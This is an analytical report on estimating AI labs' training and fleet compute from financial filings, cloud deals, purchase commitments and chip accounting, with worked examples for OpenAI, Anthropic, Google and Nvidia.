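MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu expressed the estimated cost of the models each company released about a quarter later as a share of that spending. MiniMax's share is less certain because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers rented computing but not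 the machines it owns.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments lose more time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs receive 10% of the spending and average 40% utilisation, while everything else in R&D averages 20%, final runs account for 18% of the operations.

Anthropic's IPO filing is the best new evidence on how spending divides between research and serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and estimates that serving customers took less than a third. Press reports for 2025, collected by Epoch AI, gave $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers, which puts the customer share at 40%. The definitions may differ, so the decline is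 uncertain. OpenAI's share for serving users rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025. An analyst therefore shouldn't apply one developer's split to another, or last year's split to this year.

A company's reported R&D expense does not measure research computing either. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on R&D in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*. If half of its $16.3 billion cloud bill was for research, that comes to about $8 billion, so more than half of the R&D expense apparently went on other things, such as staff.

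An analyst can still use these shares to estimate a rough total for final runs from a bill. Suppose two thirds of Anthropic's spending in early 2026, or $6 billion, was for R&D, and final runs took between 9.6% of that (OpenAI's share) and 22.6% (MiniMax's). The final runs would then have cost $570 million to $1.35 billion. At $1.50 per H100e-hour and 40% utilisation, that money would buy 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, shared among all the final runs of those six months.

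### From 5% to 50% of a fleet

A final training run can use a small share of a company's computing for the year but a large share of its fleet while it lasts. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 100,000 H100e to 385,000 during 2024, so it had roughly 200,000 in the middle of the year, when GPT-4.5 was probably in training. That run would have occupied 20% to 50% of the fleet, even though all the year's final runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending.

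The next table covers hypothetical training runs that use 5% to 50% of OpenAI's fleet, which Epoch AI estimates was 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Each run lasts 100 days at 40% utilisation and uses 16-bit numbers. The last column uses the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of the fleet.

| Share of fleet | H100e in the run | Training compute (FLOP) | Range from fleet size |
|---|---|---|---|
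| 5% | 87,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1–3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 10% | 174,000 | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.3–7.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% | 349,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 0.9–1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 30% | 523,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3–2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 50% | 872,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.1–3.7 × 10²⁷ |

The result varies tenfold with the share but less than twofold with the plausible range of fleet sizes. Better chip counts would therefore do little to narrow an estimate of OpenAI's largest training run.

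For comparison, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Half a year of growth at that rate would take the largest run to about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025, which would occupy 19% of OpenAI's fleet for 100 days.

But individual developers do not always follow the trend. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), although OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion that year. With new reinforcement learning methods, OpenAI could match a model's performance using roughly a tenth of the pretraining. It applied them to a smaller model, probably because using them on one as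 large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and too many experiments with competitors close behind. An analyst who scaled up GPT-4.5's training compute in line with spending would have predicted a run 80% larger, although the actual run was probably smaller.

The meaning of "training compute" is open to dispute. For example, a developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the compute used to train the large model should count towards the smaller model's total.

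### Changes of plan

A developer can also postpone a training run while it has the chips and is paying for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) at the end of November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). No security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

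The delay will be hard to find in Anthropic's accounts, because quarterly spending could look the same whether the chips were pretraining a new model or running experiments. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which is about $4.6 billion every six weeks. It rents most of its chips and can use them for other research during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that R&D is continuing and estimates that the delay will set back dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

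For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell from the accounts how much the delay changed. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Answering that would require a weekly record of how the company used its chips, which companies do not publish.

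OpenAI had paused training earlier in the year, for two weeks according to Kahn (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach involving Hugging Face had forced the pause. In both cases, the public learned of the change because an executive chose to mention it.

### Upper limits and earliest dates

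Financial evidence is more useful for ruling runs out. To set an upper limit, an analyst should choose generous values for every input: the whole fleet, 8-bit numbers and high utilisation. For OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, a 100-day run gives:

1.74 million × 1,979 trillion × 0.40 × 8.64 million = 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is 24 times the estimate for Grok 4, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI actually trained, but it does help to date larger runs. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP lasting 100 days would need an average of 1.46 million H100e, and OpenAI had about 384,000 at the end of 2024. If its fleet grew steadily through 2025 and every new chip joined the run on arrival, such a run could have finished at the beginning of January 2026 at the earliest. With the top of Epoch AI's intervals for the fleet, the earliest date is mid-November 2025.

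A longer run could have finished sooner. If OpenAI had shut down ChatGPT and all its experiments on 1 January 2025 and put every chip into one run, it would have reached 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-August. If half of its chips were serving users, a 100-day run would have needed an average fleet of 2.9 million H100e, well above the top of the interval for December. Even without knowing OpenAI's plans, an analyst can therefore be confident that it did not complete a run of that size in 100 days during 2025.

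Such limits are looser for developers inside larger companies. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, enough for 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days on the same assumptions. DeepMind's estimated share of that fleet could perform 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same period. Google can move chips between its businesses, so the higher figure is the safer upper limit, though reaching it would require taking every chip away from search, advertising and cloud customers for the full 100 days.

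## Reading announced deals, order backlogs and purchase commitments

Announced deals are the earliest evidence of how much computing a developer will have in later years, but their headline figures often include money that nobody is obliged to pay. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, which would total as much as $46 billion by May 2029. But either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*), so Anthropic was committed to only about six months of payments, at most $7.5 billion.

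### Grades of commitment

The table runs from the weakest kind of claim about future capacity to the strongest.

| Grade | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Nvidia and OpenAI's 2025 plan for at least 10 gigawatts | Leave it out of the central forecast |
| Option or "up to" figure | Up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon for Anthropic | Use it only as an upper limit |
| Contract with unmet conditions | $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with the neocloud Lambda | Weight it by the chance that the conditions are met |
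| Signed lease | 401 megawatts in Kentucky, leased for 20 years from the data center company TeraWulf | Count it, but allow for late construction |
| Non-cancellable minimum | At least $110 billion from Anthropic to Amazon | Treat it as a floor on spending |
| Financed construction or equipment | Google chips for Anthropic, bought with about $35 billion of debt | Count it, with a smaller allowance for delay |
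| Delivery | SpaceX's Colossus 1 | Count it in full |

Even when a contract firmly binds the customer, the supplier may not deliver the capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Lambda's $34.9 billion contract lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the building, and that the neocloud Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing. A useful warning sign is a supplier that is small relative to its commitments. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares AI developers' largest commitments with the yearly revenue of the companies that have to deliver them. The commitments were 9.9 times yearly revenue for Oracle and 3,133 times for Nscale.

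An analyst should also look for the deal in both companies' filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that only four of 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and landlords are named in both parties' filings. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but only Akamai's filings name the deal. CoreWeave announced a contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but did not mention it in any of its SEC filings.

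### Converting dollars and gigawatts into chips

A deal's dollar total is of little use without the length of the contract. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (May 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic would spend $200 billion with Google over five years, or $40 billion a year. Anthropic later disclosed a minimum commitment of $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, which averages $16.5 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The gap may come from another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing that Anthropic expects to use between 2028 and 2031 but leaves out of its table of obligations.

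The price can cover chips alone, complete servers, a whole data center, or rent that includes electricity and the owner's profit. Rent converts into chips in the same way as OpenAI's cloud bill. At the $1.70 per H100e-hour that OpenAI appeared to pay in late 2025, Google's minimum would rent:

$16.5 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760) = 1.1 million H100e

At the $1.03 estimated earlier for Anthropic, the same money would rent 1.8 million H100e. In either case, it pays for the same fleet every year, whereas buying a million H100e each year would keep enlarging the fleet. Estimates for short contracts need a higher price because Anthropic says its short-term computing costs significantly more than comparable multi-year capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

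An analyst can convert gigawatts into chips, as Epoch AI did for CoreWeave, but the announced number of gigawatts can be vague. Anthropic (2026) described its April 2026 agreement with Google and Broadcom as "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs from 2027. An investor's page by inter.capital lists about 3.5 gigawatts through 2031 for the part that Broadcom will supply, while GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and an investor in Anthropic, gives 5 gigawatts for Google and Broadcom together.

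| Reading of the headline | TPUs at 1,700 watts each | Average per year, 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 gigawatts of IT power | 2.9 million | 590,000 |
| 3.5 gigawatts of IT power | 2.1 million | 410,000 |
| 3.5 gigawatts including 30% for cooling and other loads | 1.6 million | 320,000 |

The 1,700 watts is for the current TPU v7. If the next version draws more power, each of these counts is too high.

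The dollars and gigawatts announced in a deal can reflect different levels of commitment. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon sets a minimum spend of $110 billion over ten years and covers up to 5 gigawatts. OpenAI was paying about $12.8 billion a year per gigawatt at the end of 2025 ($24.4 billion for 1.9 gigawatts). At that price, Anthropic's minimum, which averages $11 billion a year, would rent less than 0.9 gigawatts. Trainium chips are cheaper, but even at half the price the minimum would cover only about 1.7 gigawatts. Anthropic has therefore promised to pay for much less than the 5 gigawatts announced.

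### The $40 billion order for Abilene

In May 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, or about $100,000 per chip. At SemiAnalysis's price of $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a rack of 72, the order would have cost $18 billion to $19 billion, or about $20 billion with some allowance for other equipment.

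One possible explanation is that a GB200 is strictly a module with two Blackwell GPUs and one ordinary processor, so 400,000 modules would contain 800,000 GPUs at a plausible $50,000 each. But at about 2,090 watts per GPU, 800,000 GPUs would need 1.7 gigawatts before cooling, more than the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the whole site. With 400,000 GPUs, the site would need about 840 megawatts before cooling, which fits within the planned total.

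More likely, the $40 billion covered other costs as well as the chips. OpenAI's Stargate project budgeted $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt of IT power runs about 480,000 Blackwells, so the whole project would cost roughly $105,000 per chip, close to the Abilene figure. The chip count is the better number to use because it is consistent with the power supply. An analyst who knew only the $40 billion and divided it by the rack price would have estimated about 860,000 chips.

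### What became of OpenAI's 2025 deals

Stargate began in January 2025 as a four-year plan, with SoftBank and Oracle among the partners. By the end of that year, OpenAI's total computing capacity had reached 1.9 gigawatts, including capacity from Microsoft and CoreWeave that was not part of Stargate.

Nvidia's deal with OpenAI was an even weaker commitment. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026, Nvidia invested $30 billion in an OpenAI funding round, less than a third of the announced maximum.

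Oracle's contract with OpenAI was reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts. That is $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt, close to what OpenAI was already paying, so the two headline figures are consistent. Payments were due to start in 2027, so spending up to December 2026 can't be used to check the total. The contract also depends heavily on whether OpenAI can pay. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), OpenAI was reportedly raising at least $30 billion in October to fund itself until a stock-market listing in 2027.

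AMD agreed in October 2025 to supply 6 gigawatts of AI chips, with the first gigawatt starting in the second half of 2026. It began volume shipments of the MI455X on schedule. At 2,000 to 3,000 watts per chip, a gigawatt powers 330,000 to 500,000 chips. AMD sold at most 180,000 AI chips in the third quarter, by the earlier calculation, so it had almost certainly not finished supplying the first gigawatt by the end of September.

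### What Anthropic has committed to pay

Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October 2026 left the total of its commitments blank. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the filing gave several partial measures that overlapped. At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and later agreements added about $245 billion. Journalists and bloggers calculated their own totals from different parts of the filing.

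Forlini added the $125–150 billion TPU estimate to $417 billion of contracts to get $542–567 billion. She dated those contracts to 31 December 2025, but that date cannot be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion at the time.

The $637 billion total comes from The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an article by an AI-assisted news site. It covers seven suppliers, with $431 billion of minimum payments or rent and $206 billion of "up to" or pay-on-delivery amounts. The source is weak, but other reports of the filing and an earlier draft give figures for individual suppliers that add up to the same total:

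| Supplier | Billions of dollars | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 114.5 | Minimum; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | 110.0 | Minimum; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | Minimum; Anthropic can cancel capacity that arrives late |
| Broadcom | about 162 | Rent for chips |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to about 85 | Depends partly on financing and buildings |
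| Total | about 637 | |

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives "at least" $475 billion for cloud computing. This matches the table's total without Broadcom, so it includes SpaceX's $120.5 billion, even though that figure is a maximum. Kahn's upper total of $750 billion also counts leased chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives "roughly $800b", which is close to the $762 billion to $787 billion we get by adding the TPU estimate to the table's total.

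On 2 November, Anthropic supplied the missing total of $895.4 billion, which covered all the purchase commitments and leases it had signed. It raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The roughly $260 billion beyond the seven suppliers' contracts is probably mainly for data center and power agreements, some of which last 20 years. The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of payments under agreements with no fixed value, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

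About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, depends on conditions such as financing and permits or falls under contracts that one side can already end. The share that Anthropic could avoid may be larger. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027, but either company could end both SpaceX agreements by the end of May, and payments under them for June through September would total $12.4 billion. Most of that $12.4 billion must therefore be either counted as firm or missing from the total.

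The payment dates matter as much as the total. In billions of dollars:

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7 | 116 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 448 | 30 |

Spreading $895.4 billion evenly to 2045 would give about $47 billion a year, which is much too low for the years before 2031. If all $116 billion a year were spent on rent at $1.70 per H100e-hour, it would pay for 7.8 million H100e. The count would be lower because some of the money is for buildings and power, but it would rise if rental prices fell.

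### Supply commitments and cloud backlogs

Nvidia's supply commitments, its promises to buy components and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Its products cost about $29 billion to make in the October quarter, based on its reported revenue and gross margin. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than three years of production, and the increase alone nearly four quarters.

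At Nvidia's forecast margin of about 71.5%, $390 billion of costs would correspond to almost $1.4 trillion of sales. This is not a sales forecast for 2027, because the commitments may run for several years and higher memory prices increase their value without adding any chips. The commitments are good evidence that Nvidia expects to grow, since it would have to pay for parts it could not use, but an analyst needs the delivery dates and component prices to convert them into chips per year.

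A cloud company's order backlog is the revenue it has not yet recorded from signed customer contracts. Amazon's cloud division had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitment of $110 billion equaled 19% of that, and the same contract is counted in both figures, once as Amazon's sale and once as Anthropic's purchase. The rest of the backlog includes ordinary cloud services that need no AI chips.

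The reported $200 billion deal would have made up more than 40% of Google's backlog in the spring, which implies a backlog of less than $500 billion. The $121.3 billion minimum that Anthropic later disclosed in a filing would be about a quarter of that backlog. An analyst who used the press figure would have overestimated how much of the backlog was guaranteed spending by Anthropic.

Backlogs can also greatly understate demand, because they omit customers who pay as they go. Anthropic's own backlog was about $10.8 billion in June 2026, less than its revenue for the previous six months. Most of Anthropic's customers can cut their use with little or no notice, but its largest bills are fixed.

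### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the money behind these contracts comes from the companies that receive it. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought $26.0 billion of its shares when it went public in November, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That equals 37% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic is committed to paying in the year to September 2027. In April, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, $20 billion of it tied to milestones, when Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. The full investment would cover more than two years of Anthropic's minimum spending on that cloud, which averages $11 billion a year.

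*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom is lending Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent on its chips. The interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

Analysts call such arrangements circular financing. The chips belong in a count of past sales, but these sales are weaker evidence of future demand than sales to customers who pay with their own revenue. If a supplier's share price fell and the supplier stopped investing in its customers, they could lose their funding just as the supplier needed their orders. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area had become more likely to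 spread.

Nvidia had answered similar criticism a year earlier by arguing that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backed raised most of their money elsewhere. This is a fair reply for Nvidia as a whole, but it does not show how much a particular customer depends on its suppliers.

Anthropic looks fairly safe in the short term. If its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion continued for a year, the total would nearly equal the payments due by September 2027, and it held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments before selling its shares. Some of that cash came from suppliers, including Amazon and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. From late 2027, when average payments rise to $116 billion a year, Anthropic will need much higher revenue or more outside money. Amodei has said the company plans its commitments around a low-growth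 scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

Smaller cloud companies have to borrow before they can build. In October, the data center operator Firmus withdrew a $5 billion share sale in Australia, and CoreWeave's newest loan cost a percentage point more than before. Nscale still raised $3.36 billion, so lenders had not stopped funding such companies. But capacity that depends on a smaller company's next loan deserves a lower grade than capacity that Amazon or Google can pay for from profits.

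## Double counting and timing errors

Several companies can record the same chips in their accounts, each on a different date. An analyst who adds the companies' figures together, or who treats every chip sold as a chip in use, will overestimate the amount of computing.

### One rack in five companies' accounts

Suppose Nvidia sells 72 Blackwell Ultra chips to a server assembler, which builds them into a rack and sells it to a neocloud. The neocloud rents the rack to a hyperscaler that is short of capacity, and the hyperscaler rents it to an AI developer. The amounts below are invented but plausible. The chips cost $45,000 each, as in the earlier estimate, and the finished rack costs about as much as Apple reportedly paid. The rack provides about 182 H100e. The hyperscaler pays the neocloud $1.30 per H100e-hour, and the developer pays the hyperscaler $1.70.

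| Company | Entry in its accounts | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue from the chips | 3.2 |
| Server assembler | Revenue from the finished rack | 3.9 |
| Neocloud | Capex | 3.9 |
| Neocloud | First year's rental revenue | 2.1 |
| Hyperscaler | First year's cloud revenue | 2.7 |
| AI developer | First year's computing expense | 2.7 |
| Total | | 18.5 |

The total is nearly five times the price of the rack. Dividing it by the rack's price per chip would give about 340 chips instead of 72. The total would be higher if the hyperscaler treated its contract as a finance lease and included it in capex. Five-year contracts would also add about $10 million to the neocloud's order backlog and $14 million to the hyperscaler's.

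An analyst can avoid this error by counting chips at one level of the chain and using the other levels only as checks. The chip designer is usually the best level for a world total. In the example, the assembler's revenue should be somewhat higher than Nvidia's, and the neocloud's capex should match the assembler's price. The neocloud's yearly rent is a little over half the price of the rack, so a ratio several times higher would suggest that the rent covers other equipment too. Analysts usually discover double counting across a whole market when the buyers' chips add up to more than the designers sold.

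Epoch AI follows this rule in its estimates for AI developers, so it counts chips that Anthropic rents from Google towards Anthropic's capacity and not Google DeepMind's. The rule also applies to Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026, which attributes a "meaningful amount" of revenue to an unnamed AI company that bought cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI. Nvidia's sales to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave already include the chips, so adding OpenAI to a list of buyers would count them twice.

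Nvidia is also a customer of the companies it supplies. It had committed $29 billion to cloud services by late July 2026, according to its *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*. Nvidia will use some of that money to rent chips it has already sold.

### The same rack on a calendar

The next table gives possible dates for the same rack, assuming eight weeks between packaging and sale, as before, and a typical delay before the rack starts running.

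| Date | Event | Effect on the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | The neocloud orders the rack | The neocloud has a purchase commitment |
| 15 January 2026 | The hyperscaler signs a contract and prepays some rent | The neocloud has more cash and an equal liability |
| 25 May | TSMC packages the chips | Nvidia's inventory rises |
| 20 July | Nvidia delivers the chips to the assembler | Nvidia records the sale |
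| 17 August | The assembler delivers the rack | The assembler records revenue; the neocloud records equipment |
| 19 October | The neocloud switches the rack on | No new revenue during two weeks of tests |
| 2 November | The rental begins | The neocloud records its first rent; any finance lease enters the hyperscaler's accounts |

The rack starts bringing in rent 11 months after the order. The customer's prepayment arrives more than nine months before that, so an analyst who treats it as revenue will wrongly conclude that the rack is already running. If customer prepayments rise while rental revenue stays flat, that suggests the capacity has not yet arrived.

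Leases can stay out of the main accounts for much longer. Nvidia has signed data center leases lasting up to 20 years, some of which will not begin until its fiscal year 2033. Until a lease begins, it appears only in a note about future commitments. If that note lists large leases while the company's recorded lease debts barely change, the main accounts understate the capacity it has arranged. The recorded debts jump when a site opens, possibly years after the company signed the lease.

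Purchase commitments can also span several years, so they need to be split by when payment is due. Of Nvidia's $279 billion of supply commitments in July 2026, $92 billion was due in the remaining six months of fiscal 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029. If the fiscal 2028 payments are evenly spread, about $135 billion is due in the first 12 months. Counting the whole commitment as one year's purchases would give roughly double that amount.

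### Four different third quarters

Companies' fiscal years start in different months, so the same label can refer to very different periods. The "third quarter of fiscal 2026" covered these dates:

| Company | Fiscal year ends in | Third quarter of fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Late January | 28 July to 26 October 2025 |
| Oracle | May | December 2025 to February 2026 |
| Microsoft | June | January to March 2026 |
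| Broadcom | Around the start of November | Early May to early August 2026 |

Comparing companies' capital spending by fiscal year can be misleading when their fiscal years end in different months. Oracle spent $21 billion on capex in its fiscal year 2025, which is 29% of Meta's $72 billion for calendar 2025. But Oracle's fiscal year ended in May, before much of its expansion. Epoch AI instead used the four quarters to November 2025, in which Oracle spent about $35 billion, or 49% of Meta's total.

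Databases that convert fiscal quarters into calendar quarters can introduce errors of their own. OpenCapital's *Nvidia (NVDA) 10-Q SEC filing* (2026) labels Nvidia's quarter to 26 July 2026 as the third calendar quarter, although 65 of its 91 days fell in the second. Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in that quarter and $115.8 billion in the next. If it earned revenue evenly within each quarter, its revenue for July to September was:

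$96.2 billion × 26/91 + $115.8 billion × 66/91 = about $111 billion

The database's label would therefore make Nvidia's revenue look about 14% too low next to the hyperscalers' July to September capex. An analyst can often spot this kind of error by shifting one company's figures a quarter forward or back. If two series that seemed unrelated then rise and fall together, the dates were probably wrong.

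### Chips made but not sold

Nvidia's inventory nearly doubled from $10.1 billion in January 2025 to $19.8 billion in October, according to Game Industry Library (2025). Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell chip costs $6,400 to produce, so the increase would equal the production cost of 1.5 million finished chips, more than the 1.05 million that Nvidia sold in the October quarter by the earlier estimate. The true number of unsold chips was certainly much lower, because the inventory also included raw materials, unfinished chips and networking equipment.

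When a chipmaker's inventory grows faster than its revenue, supply-based and revenue-based chip counts may diverge. In the October 2025 quarter, Nvidia's inventory grew by 32% and its revenue by 22%, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. The added inventory could have been unsold chips, but Nvidia was also preparing for much higher sales, and its revenue doubled over the following year. Growth in finished products is a better sign of unsold chips than growth in total inventory, which also includes raw materials and unfinished products.

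The reported value of inventory can also fall without a sale. When a company no longer expects to recover the cost of a product, it reduces the product's value in its accounts, even though the product still exists. Nvidia's charges for this came to $3.6 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, up from $0.9 billion a year earlier, probably mostly because of the H20 chips it could not sell to China.

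### Chips sold but not running

Epoch AI assumes a deployment lag, the time between a chip's recorded sale and its first use, of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one. If a fleet grows steadily and every chip has the same lag, counting all the chips sold as running overstates the running fleet by:

G^(L ÷ 4) − 1

Here G is the factor by which the fleet grows each year and L is the lag in quarters. The table gives the overstatement for three growth rates.

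| Deployment lag | 1.3-fold growth a year | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 3% | 12% | 19% |
| One quarter | 7% | 26% | 41% |
| Two quarters | 14% | 58% | 100% |

The middle column matches the recent growth in AI computing capacity sold worldwide. Some companies grow faster. CoreWeave's installed chips, for example, increased almost fivefold in 2024. At that rate, a lag that would hardly affect the estimate for a mature business can double the apparent size of the fleet.

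Epoch AI's model estimates that only about 69% of Google's fleet was running at the end of 2025, so counting the whole fleet as running would overstate its operating capacity by 45%. Google DeepMind's estimated 46% share would then come to 2.3 million H100e instead of 1.6 million. At 2.5-fold growth a year, 69% corresponds to a lag of about 1.6 quarters, which is within Epoch AI's range but longer than its median.

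The lag matters even when a company publishes its power capacity. With a longer lag, more of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 would have been Hoppers, which do less computing per watt than Blackwells. Epoch AI finds that this uncertainty could put OpenAI's computing capacity per megawatt from 17% below the central estimate to 16% above it.

The lag also depends on its starting date. Epoch AI measures it from Nvidia's sale, but the neocloud in the example received its rack four weeks later. An estimate that starts from the neocloud's capex should therefore use a shorter lag.

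Some chips wait much longer than two quarters because the building or power supply they need is late. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call says that installed chips were fully in use and lists power among the limits on growth. This covers only installed chips, so many others could still have been in storage.

Power figures can reveal such a backlog. If a cloud company receives 100,000 Blackwells but adds only 150 megawatts of IT power, it can run about 72,000 of them at 2,090 watts each, and the other 28,000 have to wait for more power. Another clue is capex that rises quickly while depreciation (the yearly charge for wear and ageing) does not, because companies start charging depreciation only when equipment is ready for use.

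### Chips no longer in use

A running total of sales also includes chips that have failed or been scrapped. So far this has caused only a small error in estimates of computing capacity, because recent chips make up most of the total. If the capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old account for 1 ÷ 2.5⁴, or 2.6%, of all capacity sold.

The error can be larger in a count of chips, because the count grows more slowly. If it grows 1.6-fold a year, the rate estimated earlier for Nvidia, chips over four years old make up 15% of the total. Many of those are probably still working. In November 2025, Nvidia's managers said that Ampere chips, introduced in 2020, were among those fully in use.

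Retirement would matter much more if sales growth slowed. If sales grew 1.3-fold a year for a long period, chips over four years old would make up 35% of all the capacity ever sold. A gross equipment balance that grows by much less than the company's purchases is a sign of heavy retirement.

### The inquiry into Nvidia's accounting

All these methods assume that Nvidia's recorded sales are correct. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the SEC was examining potential accounting issues at the company, citing two people briefed on the matter. The *New York Times* confirmed the inquiry, which one of its sources said was at an early stage. Neither could say which accounting issues were involved, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the inquiry covered whether Nvidia's disclosures misled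 investors.

Reuters and the *Times* both pointed to a change Nvidia made in 2025, when it began classifying sales by where a customer is headquartered instead of by its billing address. Singapore then disappeared from Nvidia's list of countries. The change drew attention because US authorities had investigated Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer, over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China. It is unclear whether the accounting inquiry concerns this change, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Reclassifying sales can mislead an analyst about where chips went, but it does not change total revenue. An analyst can recognize it when a country's revenue disappears while worldwide revenue keeps growing.

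Nvidia's own review of its shipments could affect recorded sales more directly. On 4 December, the company missed the deadline for its quarterly report and said it was re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan and any effects on its accounts (ABC News, *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report*, 2026). It also disclosed weaknesses in its financial controls, including senior managers' failure to report relationships as company policy required. Nvidia warned that the weaknesses "could result in a material misstatement" (Bomey, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, 2026), but said they had not caused one in its past accounts (Second Order by TKN, *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*, 2026).

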